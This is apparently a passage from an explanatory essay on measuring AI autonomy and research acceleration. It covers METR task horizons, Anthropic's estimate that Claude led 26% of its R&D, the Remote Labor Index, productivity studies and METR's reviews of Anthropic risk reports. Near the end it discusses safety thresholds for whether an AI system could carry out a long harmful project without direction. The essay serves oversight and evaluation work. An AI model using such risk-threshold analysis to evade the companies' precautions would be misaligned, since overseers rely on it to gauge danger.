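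Horizons also vary between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that they were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 24 to 60 minutes in visual computer use. METR also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance software task paid and whether a model could do it. This makes it harder to infer that tasks are economically valuable from the fact that they are hard.

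### Tasks from real research

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Its human testers start with no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one a new recruit could do in two hours. An experienced employee might finish it much sooner. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

In November, OpenAI published figures on the work its researchers give to agents, in a second post called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model). Coding is supposed to be AI's strong point, so how easily work can be checked evidently isn't the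 only thing that matters.

The required reliability matters a lot. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with estimates based on METR's tasks. Naam's figures imply that agents succeed four times out of five only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The METR-based estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

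Part of that difference may come from the tasks. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed, whereas a researcher can easily ask an agent for something impossible. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Still, an employer has to deal with the requests people actually make, including the bad ones.

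### Who decides that Claude "led"

Anthropic measures human involvement more directly, by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It introduced this estimate in September as one of three metrics in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, called "AI leads", a person gives a high-level instruction, the AI does most of the work and people supervise. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, but none reached AL5. A typical result in OpenAI's October release would probably count as AL4, but the Riemann proof probably wouldn't, because Alpöge did more than supervise.

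The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the grading in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

Having a Claude model grade Claude's share of the work is an obvious weakness. Even an unbiased model could get this wrong, because the records may not show that a person had the important idea away from the recorded work. When Claude summarised its own work on the zeros of the zeta function, Anthropic had to correct two misattributions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the metrics from inside the company, which should help.

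The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more sudden than it was. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when a researcher who used to review every intermediate result starts reviewing only the final one. If a lot of work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or a little more trust from the staff, could have moved much of it over the line at once. The rise is still strong evidence that people at Anthropic now give less direction, and it is the kind of figure needed to judge whether AI is "autonomous", as the charter puts it.

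### Paid remote projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closer to testing the charter's other condition. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated only if they decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

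In those first results, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. That was before GPT-6 and the Claude models behind the 2026 proofs, so the figure is a baseline, not an estimate of what agents can do now. The grading method is less dated. It gives no credit to an agent that does nine-tenths of a project and leaves a person to finish it. That is right for measuring replacement, but a freelancer might still pay for such an agent.

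### More code, fewer extra releases

A measure of assisted work has to compare what people produce with and without the AI, or with different versions of it. Activity can be a misleading measure of output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both increases applied to the same programmers, they would be doing more than twice as much coding per release.

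The extra code may have gone into larger or better releases. It may also have piled up while people decided what to build, reviewed the code and fixed what didn't work. Either way, nobody could have predicted the 30% from how much code the AI wrote.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Participants had eight hours to make a model's fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

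Random assignment is a big advantage because it keeps better researchers from choosing the better model. But the experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working alone. It was also a pilot on a single task with an unusually clear measure of success. A similar experiment could give mathematicians the same open lemmas and different versions of Claude, and would show what Claude adds to an expert even if it never finished a proof by itself.

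AI's effect on a whole company is harder to measure. METR also investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Newsroom America reports a possible twofold speedup. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The twofold figure describes people and AI together, so it could be correct even if Claude fully automates nothing.

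### Forecasts, safety thresholds and hiring

Anyone forecasting when AI will replace researchers needs figures for AI working autonomously, preferably on real work. The horizon measured on benchmarks is 33 times the one from company data, a gap of about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly. If so, the lag will increase.

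Forecasts of how fast AI will improve need results from AI working with human help as well as from AI working alone. Researchers use AI agents to build the next model, and if those agents doubled the researchers' speed, an autonomous AI researcher would arrive sooner, even if no agent could yet work alone.

Safety thresholds need both autonomous figures, which help assess whether a system could carry out a long, harmful project with nobody directing it, and assisted figures, which help assess whether a company is moving too fast for its own precautions. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, since the sample was small and people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

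Six months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. They would not have crossed a threshold that required complete autonomy.

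An employer who wants to replace a freelancer with an agent needs to know how often the agent delivers acceptable work without help and what its failures cost, while one who wants to give agents to her existing staff needs to know how much more they will finish. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days. More code wouldn't justify that expense unless it led to better research. A mathematics department choosing between another postdoc and a larger computing budget would also need to know which would improve its research more, and it couldn't learn that from a list of theorems that AI had proved alone.
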